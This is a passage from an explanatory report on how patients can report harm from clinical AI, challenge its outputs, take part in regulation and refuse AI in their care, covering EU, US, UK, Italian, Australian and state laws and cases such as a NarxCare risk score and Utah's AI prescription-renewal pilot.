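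Manufacturers had asked for more than this, namely a single set of rules under device law. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. Manufacturers may still get what they asked for, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Two overlapping sets of paperwork may delay useful products without making them safer, but the AI Act's explicit duties on hospitals are worth keeping, because device law mostly regulates manufacturers.

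*Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* (Solaiman and Malik, 2024) argues that the EU's AI Act does too little to protect patients before harm occurs, and that compensation rules come too late because they apply only afterward. The European Commission has since withdrawn one of the two liability proposals the paper discusses. The other, now law, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software in products that enter the market after December 9, 2026.

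### How a patient reports harm

US patients can report a suspected problem with a device through MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme. They don't need proof that the device caused the harm. The FDA publishes device reports, without patients' names, in a database long known as MAUDE. Patients and doctors in private practice don't have to report, but manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

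In Britain, patients and healthcare staff can report harm from medical devices, including software and AI, through the Yellow Card scheme. The scheme began in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, as a way for doctors to report side effects of medicines. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs it, looks for patterns across reports and can issue safety warnings, but doesn't settle individual complaints.

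EU device law gives a patient's report somewhat more force. Suppose Ruth's hospital is in an EU country and the early warning score that missed her confusion and breathlessness is a certified medical device.

Ruth and Miriam first have to find out that a score existed. A nurse mentions it, and Miriam asks the hospital for the product's name and version. Ruth then tells the national authority for medical devices what happened, when, and what the staff later found. If the authority thinks it may be a serious incident, it must make sure the manufacturer hears of it without delay. The manufacturer then has to file an incident report or explain in writing why the event doesn't require one. If the authority disagrees, it can demand a report anyway.

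The manufacturer may find that the software worked as designed. Perhaps a nurse entered Ruth's breathing rate two hours late, which is a problem with how the hospital uses the software, or the score gives little weight to confusion, which is a design choice. If similar reports come from other hospitals, the authority may press the manufacturer to change the instructions or the score. Ruth still has a formal role, because she has obliged someone to respond. But her role is narrow, because the manufacturer answers to the authority, not to her, and the authority does not have to tell her whether her care was at fault.

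Anyone who has grounds to think that an organisation has broken the AI Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Ruth could complain without having been harmed, for example because the hospital had assigned nobody competent to oversee the software. But she couldn't usefully make that complaint about a medical device before August 2028, because the hospital would not yet have that duty. The Act doesn't entitle her to a ruling on her own case or to compensation.

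### What the reports contain

The FDA receives few reports about AI devices, and many are hard to interpret. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Babic and colleagues found fewer than a thousand reports on AI devices that the agency had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. In the same journal in 2024, Handley and colleagues examined 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 and that another 148 did not contain enough information to tell.

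Manufacturers file most reports in the FDA's device database because the law requires them to. A low number of reports from patients would be weak evidence that AI seldom harms them. A patient who has a bad reaction to a tablet knows they took it and can read its name on the box, but one whose cancer was missed on a scan may learn of it a year later, from another hospital, and may never find out that software helped read the scan. If they complain about the radiologist, the complaint goes to the hospital or a licensing board and doesn't mention the software.

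An AI error may also not look like a fault. Suppose a product finds 90% of cancers, and hospitals in one region use it each year to screen 1,000 women who have cancer. It misses 100 of them even when it works as expected. If a faulty update lowers its detection rate to 80%, it misses 200. Each of these women knows only that a scan missed her cancer. If 5% of them report it, the regulator receives ten reports instead of five, usually without knowing how many scans the software has read, and could easily mistake the increase for chance.

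### Patients' seats at regulators

Patients can also advise regulators directly. The FDA set up a Patient Engagement Advisory Committee for medical devices, with nine core voting members drawn from patients, carers and people who represent them. It discussed AI devices in October 2020. Its votes are advisory, and it considers general questions, not whether a particular product may go on sale.

The FDA also has expert panels that advise on individual devices. US law gives each panel a consumer representative and an industry representative, who can't vote. Patient representatives who join the panels don't vote either. Even a vote would give them little influence over most AI products, because FDA staff usually decide on 510(k) submissions without asking a panel.

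In the EU, notified bodies assess devices, and device law does not require them to include patients. Patients have a stronger role in medicines regulation, where the European Medicines Agency's drug safety committee has a member who represents patients' organisations and can vote on its recommendations. But that committee examines a few contested safety questions in depth, which a patient member could not do for hundreds of routine software submissions. A vote would probably matter more on general standards, such as how many cancers a product may miss or what its public summary must disclose.

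### The PATIENT AI Act draft

In the US, Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act on October 29, 2026. The full title is the Protecting Americans Through Intelligent, Ethical, and Transparent Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Act. The draft is not yet a formal bill, and the committee took comments on it until December 1.

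According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the draft would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which the federal health technology office oversees. The committee says this would subject riskier tools to rigorous scrutiny and widen access to the others. The FDA could also assess software changes on a rolling basis, so improved versions reach patients sooner. A new payment pathway would encourage health services to adopt AI.

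Patients could benefit from all this through better products, but none of the provisions that ExecutiveGov describes would give them a right to know about AI in their care, refuse it or have a person review its output. In its letter *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom asks the committee to add all three rights. It also wants independent patient organisations, including those representing people injured by medical products, to take part in the liability discussions that the draft envisages. The group campaigns for "health freedom", and some of its requests, such as a ban on compulsory treatment based only on AI predictions, go well beyond device safety.

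### What regulators and patients can each see

Regulators can see a manufacturer's test results, compare products, and demand data that a company would never give to a patient. In the screening example, they could find the faulty update by having the manufacturer test both versions on the same scans, which a patient could not do.

A regulator's evidence often covers only the software's output, but patients know what happened next. They may have gone home with a reassuring result and then got worse, or found that the advice assumed they were still taking a drug they had stopped. They also move between hospitals, so they may be the only people who know both that one hospital's scan was clear and that another found cancer six months later.

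Hospitals could make patients' reports of harm much more useful by recording the name and version of any AI that contributed to a result and giving both to the patient along with the result. A regulator could then match a patient's report to a particular version of a product.

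## Arguments for and against giving patients and the public a formal role

Patients could send regulators better reports without gaining any other power, so the arguments for a larger role rest on other facts: patients live with the results of a decision, know their own values and histories, do not profit from the AI, and are subject to rules that other people write. These facts support different powers. For example, a patient's wish to avoid a long recovery is a good reason to let her choose between treatments, but it gives her no special insight into where a hospital should set an alarm threshold.

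### Choosing between treatments

One argument for a formal role is that patients suffer most of the harm when an AI-supported decision goes wrong. People have a strong claim to control what may seriously harm them, so patients should have some control over these decisions. A critic can reply that having a lot at stake does not make anyone competent. Airline passengers could die in a bad landing, and they can decide not to board, but nobody thinks they should help to fly the plane. Similarly, patients' stake in the outcome supports a power to decline a treatment, but not to tell a radiologist how to read a scan. It may also support a right to decline the use of AI, which the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed.

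Another argument for giving patients a role is that, for many conditions, the evidence does not show that one treatment is best for everyone. The right choice then depends on what the patient wants to protect or avoid. The patient usually knows this best, so an AI recommendation should not settle the matter alone. Weinstein and Gurel (2026), in the *Los Angeles Times*, describe a retired teacher whose heart rhythm an AI symptom checker had flagged as abnormal. The tool favoured an invasive procedure, and the teacher arrived frightened and convinced that there was only one correct course. But the teacher mostly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which also had good evidence, suited those goals better. Weinstein and Gurel estimate that roughly a quarter of US health spending involves decisions in which patients' preferences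 meaningfully affect the outcome.

The two doctors, one of whom also works for Microsoft, write that AI cannot address the question of what matters most to a patient. This is too strong, because a chatbot can easily ask, and it may have more time than a doctor to hear the answer. But the answer still has to come from the patient, who needs a way to object if the software misinterprets it. The argument also covers only decisions that depend on someone's values, which excludes questions such as whether a scan shows a bleed.

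### Correcting the facts

Even good AI software can produce a wrong output if the patient's record is wrong. Patients know things that the record omits or misstates, so they should be able to correct it. *Against the silence*, a study of patient safety surveys, points out that patients are also the only people physically present at all of their treatments and consultations.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, includes a 2021 *WIRED* report about a patient called Kathryn. NarxCare, software that uses prescription records to estimate a patient's risk of overdose, had given her a high score. According to the reporter's later account, the score led a hospital to stop her opioids, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient during treatment for painful endometriosis. Kathryn did not have a drug problem. She took a sedative that is a known risk alongside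 opioids, but the likely explanation for the high score was that her two sick dogs' prescriptions were in her name, which made it look as though she was collecting drugs from several doctors. A second doctor with the same record would have seen the same suspicious pattern. Kathryn found the explanation online, where other patients were comparing notes about such scores. *Clinicians' Perspective on NarxCare* (Buonora and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians in more than 45 US states see NarxCare scores in patients' electronic records.

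Someone who misuses opioids also has a reason to offer an innocent explanation, so doctors cannot simply believe every patient. But they can often check. A vet could have confirmed Kathryn's account in one phone call. What patients know privately therefore supports a right to have a disputed fact investigated and, if it is wrong, to have the record corrected and the score recalculated. It does not require doctors to take a patient's word or ignore the score.

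Sometimes the patient's word is the only evidence. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who goes to a psychiatric emergency department for help with suicidal thoughts. A model predicts that they are unlikely to need urgent care, partly because of an old diagnosis, and staff refer them back to their usual clinic. The article calls this testimonial injustice, which means giving someone's word less credit than it deserves. Nobody can verify suicidal thoughts as they would a prescription, but wrongly dismissing them could be fatal. The article proposes that a clinician assess the patient instead of relying on the model's output alone.

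In *Automated opioid risk scores*, Pozzi (2023) argues that scores like Kathryn's can also cause what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts they need to understand what is happening to them. Kathryn could hardly dispute the dogs' prescriptions before she knew they might count against her. A right to correct errors therefore does little for patients who cannot find out what information the software used.

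### Asking for an independent review

A hospital that bought AI to save staff time has a reason not to look closely for the AI's errors, and so does the company that sold it. Patients do not share these incentives, so they should be able to make someone check for errors. Holm and Ploug (2024) make a related point about car mechanics in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*. They say customers usually doubt a mechanic's advice because mechanics earn money from repairs, and seldom because the customers think they know more about cars.

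But patients have interests of their own. They may want an earlier operation or a particular drug, and some patient organisations take money from companies that sell treatments. This matters less if patients can start a review but not decide it, just as courts let an injured person bring a case but not judge it. The reviewer should have nothing to gain from either outcome. If the hospital sends Ruth's challenge to the doctor who accepted the AI's output, or to the vendor, she loses most of the benefit of her independence.

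### When a second check pays

Patients will notice a few of the AI errors that clinicians miss, but this is not enough to show that they would make care safer as a second check. In a hypothetical example, AI errs in 50 of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 30 of the errors. Patients then challenge 30 decisions. Two of these challenges identify missed errors and 28 are false alarms. If reviewers recognise both errors, the number of uncorrected errors falls from 20 to 18, and the hospital reviews 15 decisions for each error it corrects.

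Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let B be the harm avoided by correcting an error, c the cost of one review, w the chance that a reviewer wrongly changes a sound decision, and h the harm from that change. The extra check pays when

2B > 30c + 28wh

If reviewers never spoil a sound decision, w is zero, and the benefit of correcting an error has to outweigh the burden of 15 reviews. At ten minutes a review, the hospital spends two and a half hours on each corrected error, which is worthwhile for a missed cancer but not for a misspelt street name. If a wrongly changed decision is as harmful as an uncorrected error, the check does more harm than good once reviewers give in too easily and change more than 1 in 14 of the sound decisions that patients challenge, even without counting the burden of the reviews.

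Real patients may be right more often. *Patient safety in primary care* describes a survey in which 29% of 2,582 patients reported negative effects of hospital care. Physicians reviewed these cases and judged 71% to be adverse events. But these patients were reporting harm they believed they had suffered, which is easier to recognise than an error in an AI output.

The benefit also depends on what patients know. Suppose the AI and the doctor both miss a tumour, and the doctor tells the patient that the scan is clear. A patient who knows only this has no reason to object. Patients who rely on a doctor's account will mostly spot errors that the doctor has already found. They may still raise false alarms because they are anxious or have misunderstood something. The table shows this effect using variations of the invented example.

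| What patients can draw on | Errors caught, of the 20 that clinicians missed | False alarms | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the clinician tells them | 0 | 28 | No errors caught |
| Some knowledge of their own | 2 | 28 | 15 |
| Their own knowledge and the full record | 5 | 28 | 6.6 |

Hospitals have long used a second check when nurses give medicines, with disappointing results. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), researchers watched nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of them, but only 36 got an independent check. For 3,296, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each check took 6.4 minutes on average. An earlier review, *Effectiveness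 of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only three good-quality studies, one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors.

The 36 independent checks are too few to show whether independence would have helped. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before hearing what the first nurse found. For Ruth, the equivalent would be to read the draft note before her surgeon summarises it.

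Errors were less common when nurses in the children's hospital double-checked a dose without being required to. This may be because more careful nurses did more of these checks. Still, the result is a reason to prefer letting patients start a check when something seems wrong over making every patient sign a form.

Even a good check takes time away from other patients, who had no say in the challenge. A 6.4-minute review would take more than half as long as the median consultation in the Kenyan trial. Hospitals can save time by limiting reviews to serious errors that they can still correct, and by having someone other than the treating doctor sort the requests. In an emergency, even explaining the options could delay treatment dangerously, so Yu would allow exceptions depending on the risk.

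### Whether patients need to understand the software

A common argument against patient oversight is that most patients lack the medical and statistical knowledge needed to judge an AI model, so their challenges would mostly waste time. Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, reply that patients can improve a doctor's reasoning without such expertise. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who listen to one another and try to see the point of each contribution. On this view, patients help to interpret the AI's output instead of only stating their preferences after the doctor has interpreted it.

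Suppose software rates Ruth's tumour as low-risk, and she asks her surgeon why he agrees. Even if she can't judge his answer, expecting the question makes him look for reasons beyond the software's rating, and he may find he has none. Salloch and Eriksen cite research showing that people reason more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision but don't know exactly which reasons they will need. They suggest that hospitals make patients' questions an expected part of care, and that software display the relevant data next to its advice so that doctors can check it.

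The evidence that patients' questions would reduce automation bias is indirect. Salloch and Eriksen acknowledge that earlier attempts to reduce it by making users more accountable had little success. They make the plausible but unconfirmed prediction that patients' questions will work better because a conversation puts a less static kind of pressure on the doctor.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe patients' contributions as mainly psychological, since patients prompt doctors to think but seldom supply new knowledge. This prompting would still be useful if the doctor has other evidence to examine, such as the scan itself, but much less so if the doctor has only the software's rating.

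Holm and Ploug object that none of this is specific to AI. If patients' questions improve doctors' reasoning, they should do so for any medical decision. They agree that doctors should reason with patients who want to, and that explanations should be available on request, but they argue that patients have no obligation to take part in that reasoning.

They also reject Salloch and Eriksen's suggestion that a simple explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. A doctor who knew both reassuring and worrying facts about a system could then succeed by mentioning only the reassuring ones. This objection is convincing because a patient who is meant to help catch errors needs the worrying facts most.

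Another argument against a formal role is that it could shift responsibility to sick people. If Ruth has the right to check her record, a hospital might later ask why she didn't notice the mistake. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which patients and clinicians take the blame for failures of a system they cannot see into. Salloch and Eriksen answer that inviting patients to reason about a decision does not make them liable for it. This distinction needs legal backing, such as a rule that a patient's failure to use a power never counts against them. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have given clinicians similar protection.

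Many patients will also not use such powers. In interviews for *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, several patients said they would do as the doctor said where AI was concerned. A hospital therefore cannot drop any of its own checks and rely on patients to make up for them.

### A say in the rules

People who are subject to a rule should have a say in it, at least when the rule affects them seriously and experts cannot settle it by evidence alone. One such rule in clinical AI is the alarm threshold, which determines how many missed patients a hospital accepts to save nurses' time. So patients and the public should have a say in how hospitals set it.

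The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential account of what this requires, called accountability for reasonableness. They proposed it in 1997 for insurers that limit care, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. The problem is that fair-minded people disagree about how to share scarce resources. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, gives the example of an expensive chemotherapy that extends life by two months in about 60% of patients who have no other options. Some people would pay for it to give desperate patients a last chance. Others would spend the money where it does more good. When no agreed principle can settle such a dispute, Daniels and Sabin ask for a fair process with four conditions, which could apply to an early warning score as follows:

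- Publicity: the hospital publishes the threshold and its reasons for choosing it.
- Relevance: the reasons concern how to meet patients' needs fairly with limited resources. The number of available nurses would qualify, but a discount from the vendor in return for a certain setting would not.
- Appeals and revision: people can challenge the threshold, and the hospital can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
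- Enforcement: a regulator or the hospital itself makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

The appeals condition most clearly gives patients a formal role. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) discusses committees that dealt with the introduction of new medical technologies. After revision, their decisions took better account of differences between patients, but Daniels thought that the people affected should also be able to appeal. Appeals can help other patients as well as the one whose decision is challenged. If several families report that a score ignored sudden confusion, the hospital has a reason to change how it is calculated.

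A fair process does not guarantee a correct decision. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (2021) compares it to a criminal trial, where people can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate even if they think the defendant did it. *The ethical canary* points out that people also dispute what makes a process fair and which reasons are relevant, so accountability for reasonableness may move the disagreement to those questions.

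Rid objects, more seriously, that in Daniels's version health providers make the decisions and the people subject to them can only appeal. Patients may not even know there is a decision to appeal, because providers have to make it accessible but don't have to tell anyone about it. Daniels values public involvement for what it adds to the discussion but doesn't think fairness requires it. Rid would add a duty to involve the public and another to exclude decision makers with serious conflicts of interest. Without these additions, the framework supports a right to reasons and an appeal, but not a vote.

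One problem with giving the public a vote is that the few representatives who cast it may differ a great deal from the patients they are supposed to speak for. Andrea Downing, co-founder of a patient-led group called the Light Collective, told the podcast Tradeoffs in 2024 that she could not represent everybody if she was the only patient in the room. Daniels noticed that one lay member on a heart committee was less effective than three on a cancer committee, although the two committees may have differed in other ways. Rid answers that imperfect representation is better than none, just as societies keep criminal courts even though they sometimes convict innocent people.

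This answer works better for advice than for binding votes. An unrepresentative member can still notice that a leaflet makes no sense or that a score doesn't account for disabled patients. But if the reason for a vote is that people should have a say in the rules they live under, how the members were chosen matters.

### Who gains from a right to challenge

A right that is open to everyone may mostly help people who are already confident, educated or well connected. Yu warns that the patients with the most to gain are often the least able to use such rights, because they are too ill, cannot decide for themselves or struggle with digital tools. Even people who find an error may not report it. In *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access*, only 56% of parents who noticed an error in their child's medical record reported it. Abolishing the right would leave only the confident patients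 with influence, which they could still use informally. A better remedy is to make some reviews automatic, for example whenever AI recommends ending a treatment, so that they don't depend on anyone asking.

Automatic reviews do not help when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Correcting an error in Ruth's record harms nobody else, but when a patient successfully appeals for an organ, someone else may not get it.

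Ladin and Hanto (2013), in *Rationing Lung Transplants*, discuss the case of Sarah Murnaghan, a critically ill ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis. US patients aged 12 or over had an allocation score that reflected how urgently they needed new lungs. Younger children had no score because there was too little data on them, and the rules restricted them to the few lungs from donors under 12. Sarah's parents asked for an exception through her doctors. When that failed, they turned to the media, politicians and finally a federal judge, in a case in which other patients on the adult list had no part. Under a ten-day court order, Sarah received two lung transplants from adult donors.

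Ladin and Hanto accept that the rule was partly arbitrary, since age is a poor guide to whether lungs will fit. But they argue that court appeals favour wealthier families and make the system less predictable. They also criticise the expert panel that the transplant network then set up to hear appeals, because it relied on doctors to appeal for their patients. They propose giving every child a score automatically and considering those who met the size and urgency criteria for adult lungs. Only 11 children aged 6 to 11 were waiting at the time, so adults would have lost little.

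A challenge can also change the rule for everyone. After one woman sued, the US transplant system stopped limiting the search for lung recipients to fixed local areas and began considering patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, according to Cystic Fibrosis News Today's *Woman's Lawsuit Put Emphasis on 'Urgency' in Deciding Organ Transplants in US*. The new distance was still arbitrary, but it applied equally to patients who could not have afforded a lawyer.

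## Consent and the right to refuse AI

A patient who distrusts an AI system may want to keep it out of their care from the start, instead of challenging its output afterwards. Doctors must generally respect an adult's refusal of treatment, even an unwise one. It is much less clear whether they must respect a refusal of software that helps them make a diagnosis.

### Treatment, tests and the software behind them

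Consent law developed mainly to protect people's bodies. A surgeon who operates without a patient's agreement may commit battery, but software that reads a slide does not touch the patient.

Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, examined the problem in an NHS test for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects cells from the gullet, and AI helps analyse slides of those cells. The researchers held workshops with 31 people, including developers, pathologists, lawyers and patients' representatives.

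Under English law, patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. Redrup Hill and colleagues see no reason why patients couldn't also object to AI reading their slides. But they have no common-law right to decide how a laboratory processes their samples, so they probably cannot insist that a pathologist read the slides instead. A patient who objects to the AI may therefore have to choose between an AI-read test and no test.

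The participants disagreed about whether patients should have a choice about the use of AI. Legal and ethical experts warned that the NHS is "not designed for choice" and that offering a choice could be unethical when resources are so short. Pathologists and developers pointed out that nobody currently tells patients how a laboratory processes their slides. But the group also thought it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other option.

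Data protection law gives patients a stronger claim if no human is meaningfully involved in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. If the decision uses health data, the exceptions are explicit consent and substantial public interest. Britain rewrote its version of the article in 2025 but kept tighter limits for health data.

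Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a clinician makes the final decision. It is less clear whether the article applies when the clinician approves almost everything the AI recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, and a patient could try the same argument about a diagnostic score. But neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*.

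### The case for a right to refuse

In *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 87 US patients. The patients felt they should be able to opt out of AI if they objected strongly. None reported any experience of AI in their own care.

Ploug and Holm proposed a right to refuse AI in 2020. A patient could insist that a doctor make the diagnosis and plan the treatment, though the doctor could still use equipment that contains AI. They argued that doctors help patients work out what they want, and that software may not do this as well. They also argued that AI can be biased and hard to explain, and that patients may reasonably worry about its effects on society.

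*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) makes worry about AI's effect on society the main justification for a right to refuse it. A patient who thinks medicine is becoming too dependent on AI can act on that belief by refusing its use in their care, much as a shopper might boycott a company. Ploug and Holm would protect only concerns that are rational and that the patient could defend in public debate.

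This condition would be hard to apply. A doctor would have to decide whether a patient's political or religious objection was reasonable, although the same patient could refuse surgery without giving any reason. It would be simpler to accept any objection and ask whether the hospital can reasonably provide an alternative.

Ploug and Holm acknowledge that refusal is a weak protection against AI errors. Patients who refuse AI also give up its benefits, and as those benefits grow, fewer people will want to refuse. They prefer a right to an independent second opinion, which lets a patient use the AI and still have its output checked. They also argue that patients should have the right to choose a fully automated decision if it is likely to be better than one that involves a human.

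In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues proposed a wider set of rights in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, patients would have the right to:

- request an explanation of an AI-generated diagnosis or treatment plan
- give or withdraw consent to it
- seek a second opinion
- refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent.

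The last right would apply, for example, if a health service used people's social media posts to look for signs of depression.

The proposal criticizes the EU's AI Act, arguing that regulating systems according to their risk neglects patients' individual preferences, the long-term effects of AI on health care, and patients' lack of power in regulation. The point about preferences is convincing. One patient may want the most accurate software available, while another would accept slightly lower accuracy from a doctor who can explain the diagnosis. A regulator that approves a product for everyone cannot satisfy both. But a right to withdraw consent satisfies the second patient only if such a doctor is available.

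### Objections to the right

Honouring a patient's right to refuse AI can be expensive because somebody has to provide the alternative. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a patient who wants to keep a language model away from their data or care and one who wants the hospital to run a separate service without it. They think the first claim can be strong, especially where privacy is at stake, but that the second has to be weighed against other patients' needs.

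In the Swedish mammography trial, AI saved time mostly by dropping the second radiologist's reading, so each woman who refused AI would need a second radiologist to read her mammogram. A hospital could manage this for a few women, but it would be harder if the hospital employed fewer radiologists because of the AI.

Patients who refuse AI may also get worse care. If the Swedish trial's detection rates held elsewhere, then out of every 1,000 women with breast cancer, ordinary double reading would miss 67 more than screening with AI. Hospitals that let patients refuse AI should tell them about a difference this large.

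A model's average performance may not hold for every group of patients. Temsah and colleagues point out that patients from groups with little representation in a model's training or test data may have good reason to doubt that it works for them. They want hospitals to disclose what is known about its performance in such groups, and to monitor whether patients who refuse it have worse results.

The most basic objection is that AI does not deserve special treatment. Pruski (2024), in *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, notes that UK law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or that particular patient, would consider significant. AI is not a risk in itself, and a human may be just as likely to make a mistake. Hospitals don't ask patients to consent to automated blood analysers, and a patient who demanded manual analysis would seem odd.

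Pruski thinks AI could become equally ordinary. If care without it were clearly inferior, a doctor might decline to provide that care, just as doctors today would decline to treat someone by bloodletting. The World Health Organization has said patients who withhold consent to AI should still get essential services. Pruski doubts hospitals can always guarantee this and would protect patients mainly by evaluating and regulating the technology. But while AI is still unfamiliar, he thinks it may be prudent to tell patients when it contributes substantially to their diagnosis or treatment.

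The comparison with blood analysers works well for a product that regulators have checked and that performs reliably, but less well for a risk score that a hospital built itself or a general-purpose language model that no medical regulator has examined. It also doesn't cover objections unrelated to accuracy. A patient may think an AI scribe writes excellent notes and still not want a company to process a recording of the consultation.

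### What the laws grant

Laws on clinical AI can give patients three different protections. Notice means someone must tell patients about the AI. Consent means staff need patients' agreement before using it. A right to refuse with a human alternative means patients can say no and still get care from a person. Laws in Italy, Texas, California and Rhode Island mainly provide notice, though people sometimes describe them as protecting patients' choice.

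Italy's Law 132/2025 gives patients the right to know that their care involves AI, but not the right to refuse the AI. It limits AI to a supporting role, leaves the decision to medical professionals, and prohibits using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

Two Texas laws require providers to tell patients when they use AI, but neither requires them to offer care without it. Since September 2025, SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when AI is used in a health service or treatment. Providers must do so no later than the day the care begins, except in an emergency.

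Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health to include a disclaimer and instructions for contacting a person. Neither is required if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message before it is sent, so the patient may never learn that AI wrote it.

Accounts of Rhode Island's 2026 law on AI scribes disagree about whether patients can opt out. Its Senate sponsor, Pamela Lauria, said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026) that they could. The trade publication JUCM also reports that the law requires an opt-out process.

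Rhode Island's statute does not give patients a right to refuse AI documentation. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes the operative section in full. It requires providers that use AI to document visits to notify patients and to check the AI-generated notes for accuracy afterwards. The version introduced in February, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), required only notice, and legislators later added the accuracy check. A patient can ask a clinic to turn off its AI scribe, but this law doesn't oblige the clinic to agree.

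In the same month, Rhode Island's governor signed a separate mental health care law that requires written consent for AI in recorded therapy sessions, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The scribe law, passed by the same legislature, requires only notice. It is also weak in practice because it specifies no penalties or formal means of enforcement, as Mondaq notes.

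The table compares these laws with Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives patients more power but covers far fewer decisions.

| Law | AI it covers | Notice | Consent to the AI | Human alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | AI in health care | Yes | No | No |
| Texas, SB 1188 and HB 149 | AI in diagnosis, treatment and other health services | Yes | No | No |
| California, AB 3030 | AI-written clinical messages that no professional has reviewed | Yes | No | Only instructions for contacting a person |
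| Rhode Island, scribe law | AI that documents visits | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Yes | Usually, unless a law permits the decision in the public interest | Usually, on request |

The content of a notice can affect what patients do. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier* reports that the share of patients consenting to AI at NYU Langone Health in New York fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when they learned how their data would be stored. A clinic in Rhode Island could comply with the law by posting a sign that says only that it uses AI to write notes, but some of its patients might object if they knew where the recordings went.

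### Patients turned away in Australia

In 2026 the campaign group Digital Rights Watch called for Australians to have a legal right to refuse AI scribes without losing access to care. It said some doctors were already turning away patients who refused.

New Atlas' *AI medical scribe consent raises patient rights concerns* is a first-hand account by a patient whose doctor asked to use Heidi, a commercial AI scribe. The patient wanted to know where data from the conversation would go and which companies would handle it, but the doctor could say little. When the patient declined, the doctor refused to hold the consultation without the scribe.

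The doctor also said that nothing was recorded, but Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch told the writer that the audio must be recorded before it goes to the scribe, and that most services delete it after transcription. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence for correcting an error in the note.

Sulston argued that consent is invalid if a patient gives it under threat of losing treatment. Australia's health regulator tells practitioners to get informed consent before they use an AI scribe, and recording a private conversation without consent is a crime in some states. These rules protect patients from secret recording. But outside emergencies, doctors in private practice can generally choose whom they treat, so a patient who refuses may have to leave. A right to consent is therefore not enough to settle a dispute over refusal in the patient's favour.

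One patient's story and a campaign group's reports can't show how often this happens. But protecting these patients would probably take doctors little extra time. With the 30% saving seen at the Amsterdam heart clinic, a doctor who spends ten minutes per patient writing notes by hand would spend seven with a scribe. If 3 of the doctor's 30 patients in a day declined the scribe, the doctor would spend nine extra minutes on notes. This is a much smaller burden than finding a second radiologist for every mammogram.

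A general right to decline an AI scribe without losing the appointment seems reasonable. There could be exceptions, such as when a doctor has a disability that makes typing difficult. The clinic could then offer the patient another doctor.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Refusal may matter more when no clinician reviews the AI's decision. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, under an agreement that relaxes some state rules for the trial. For $4, the system checks the patient's prescription history and asks about their health. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

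The pilot has several safeguards. The AI can only renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It cannot renew controlled drugs such as opioids, medicines for attention deficit disorder, or injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can act alone in that class. The company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

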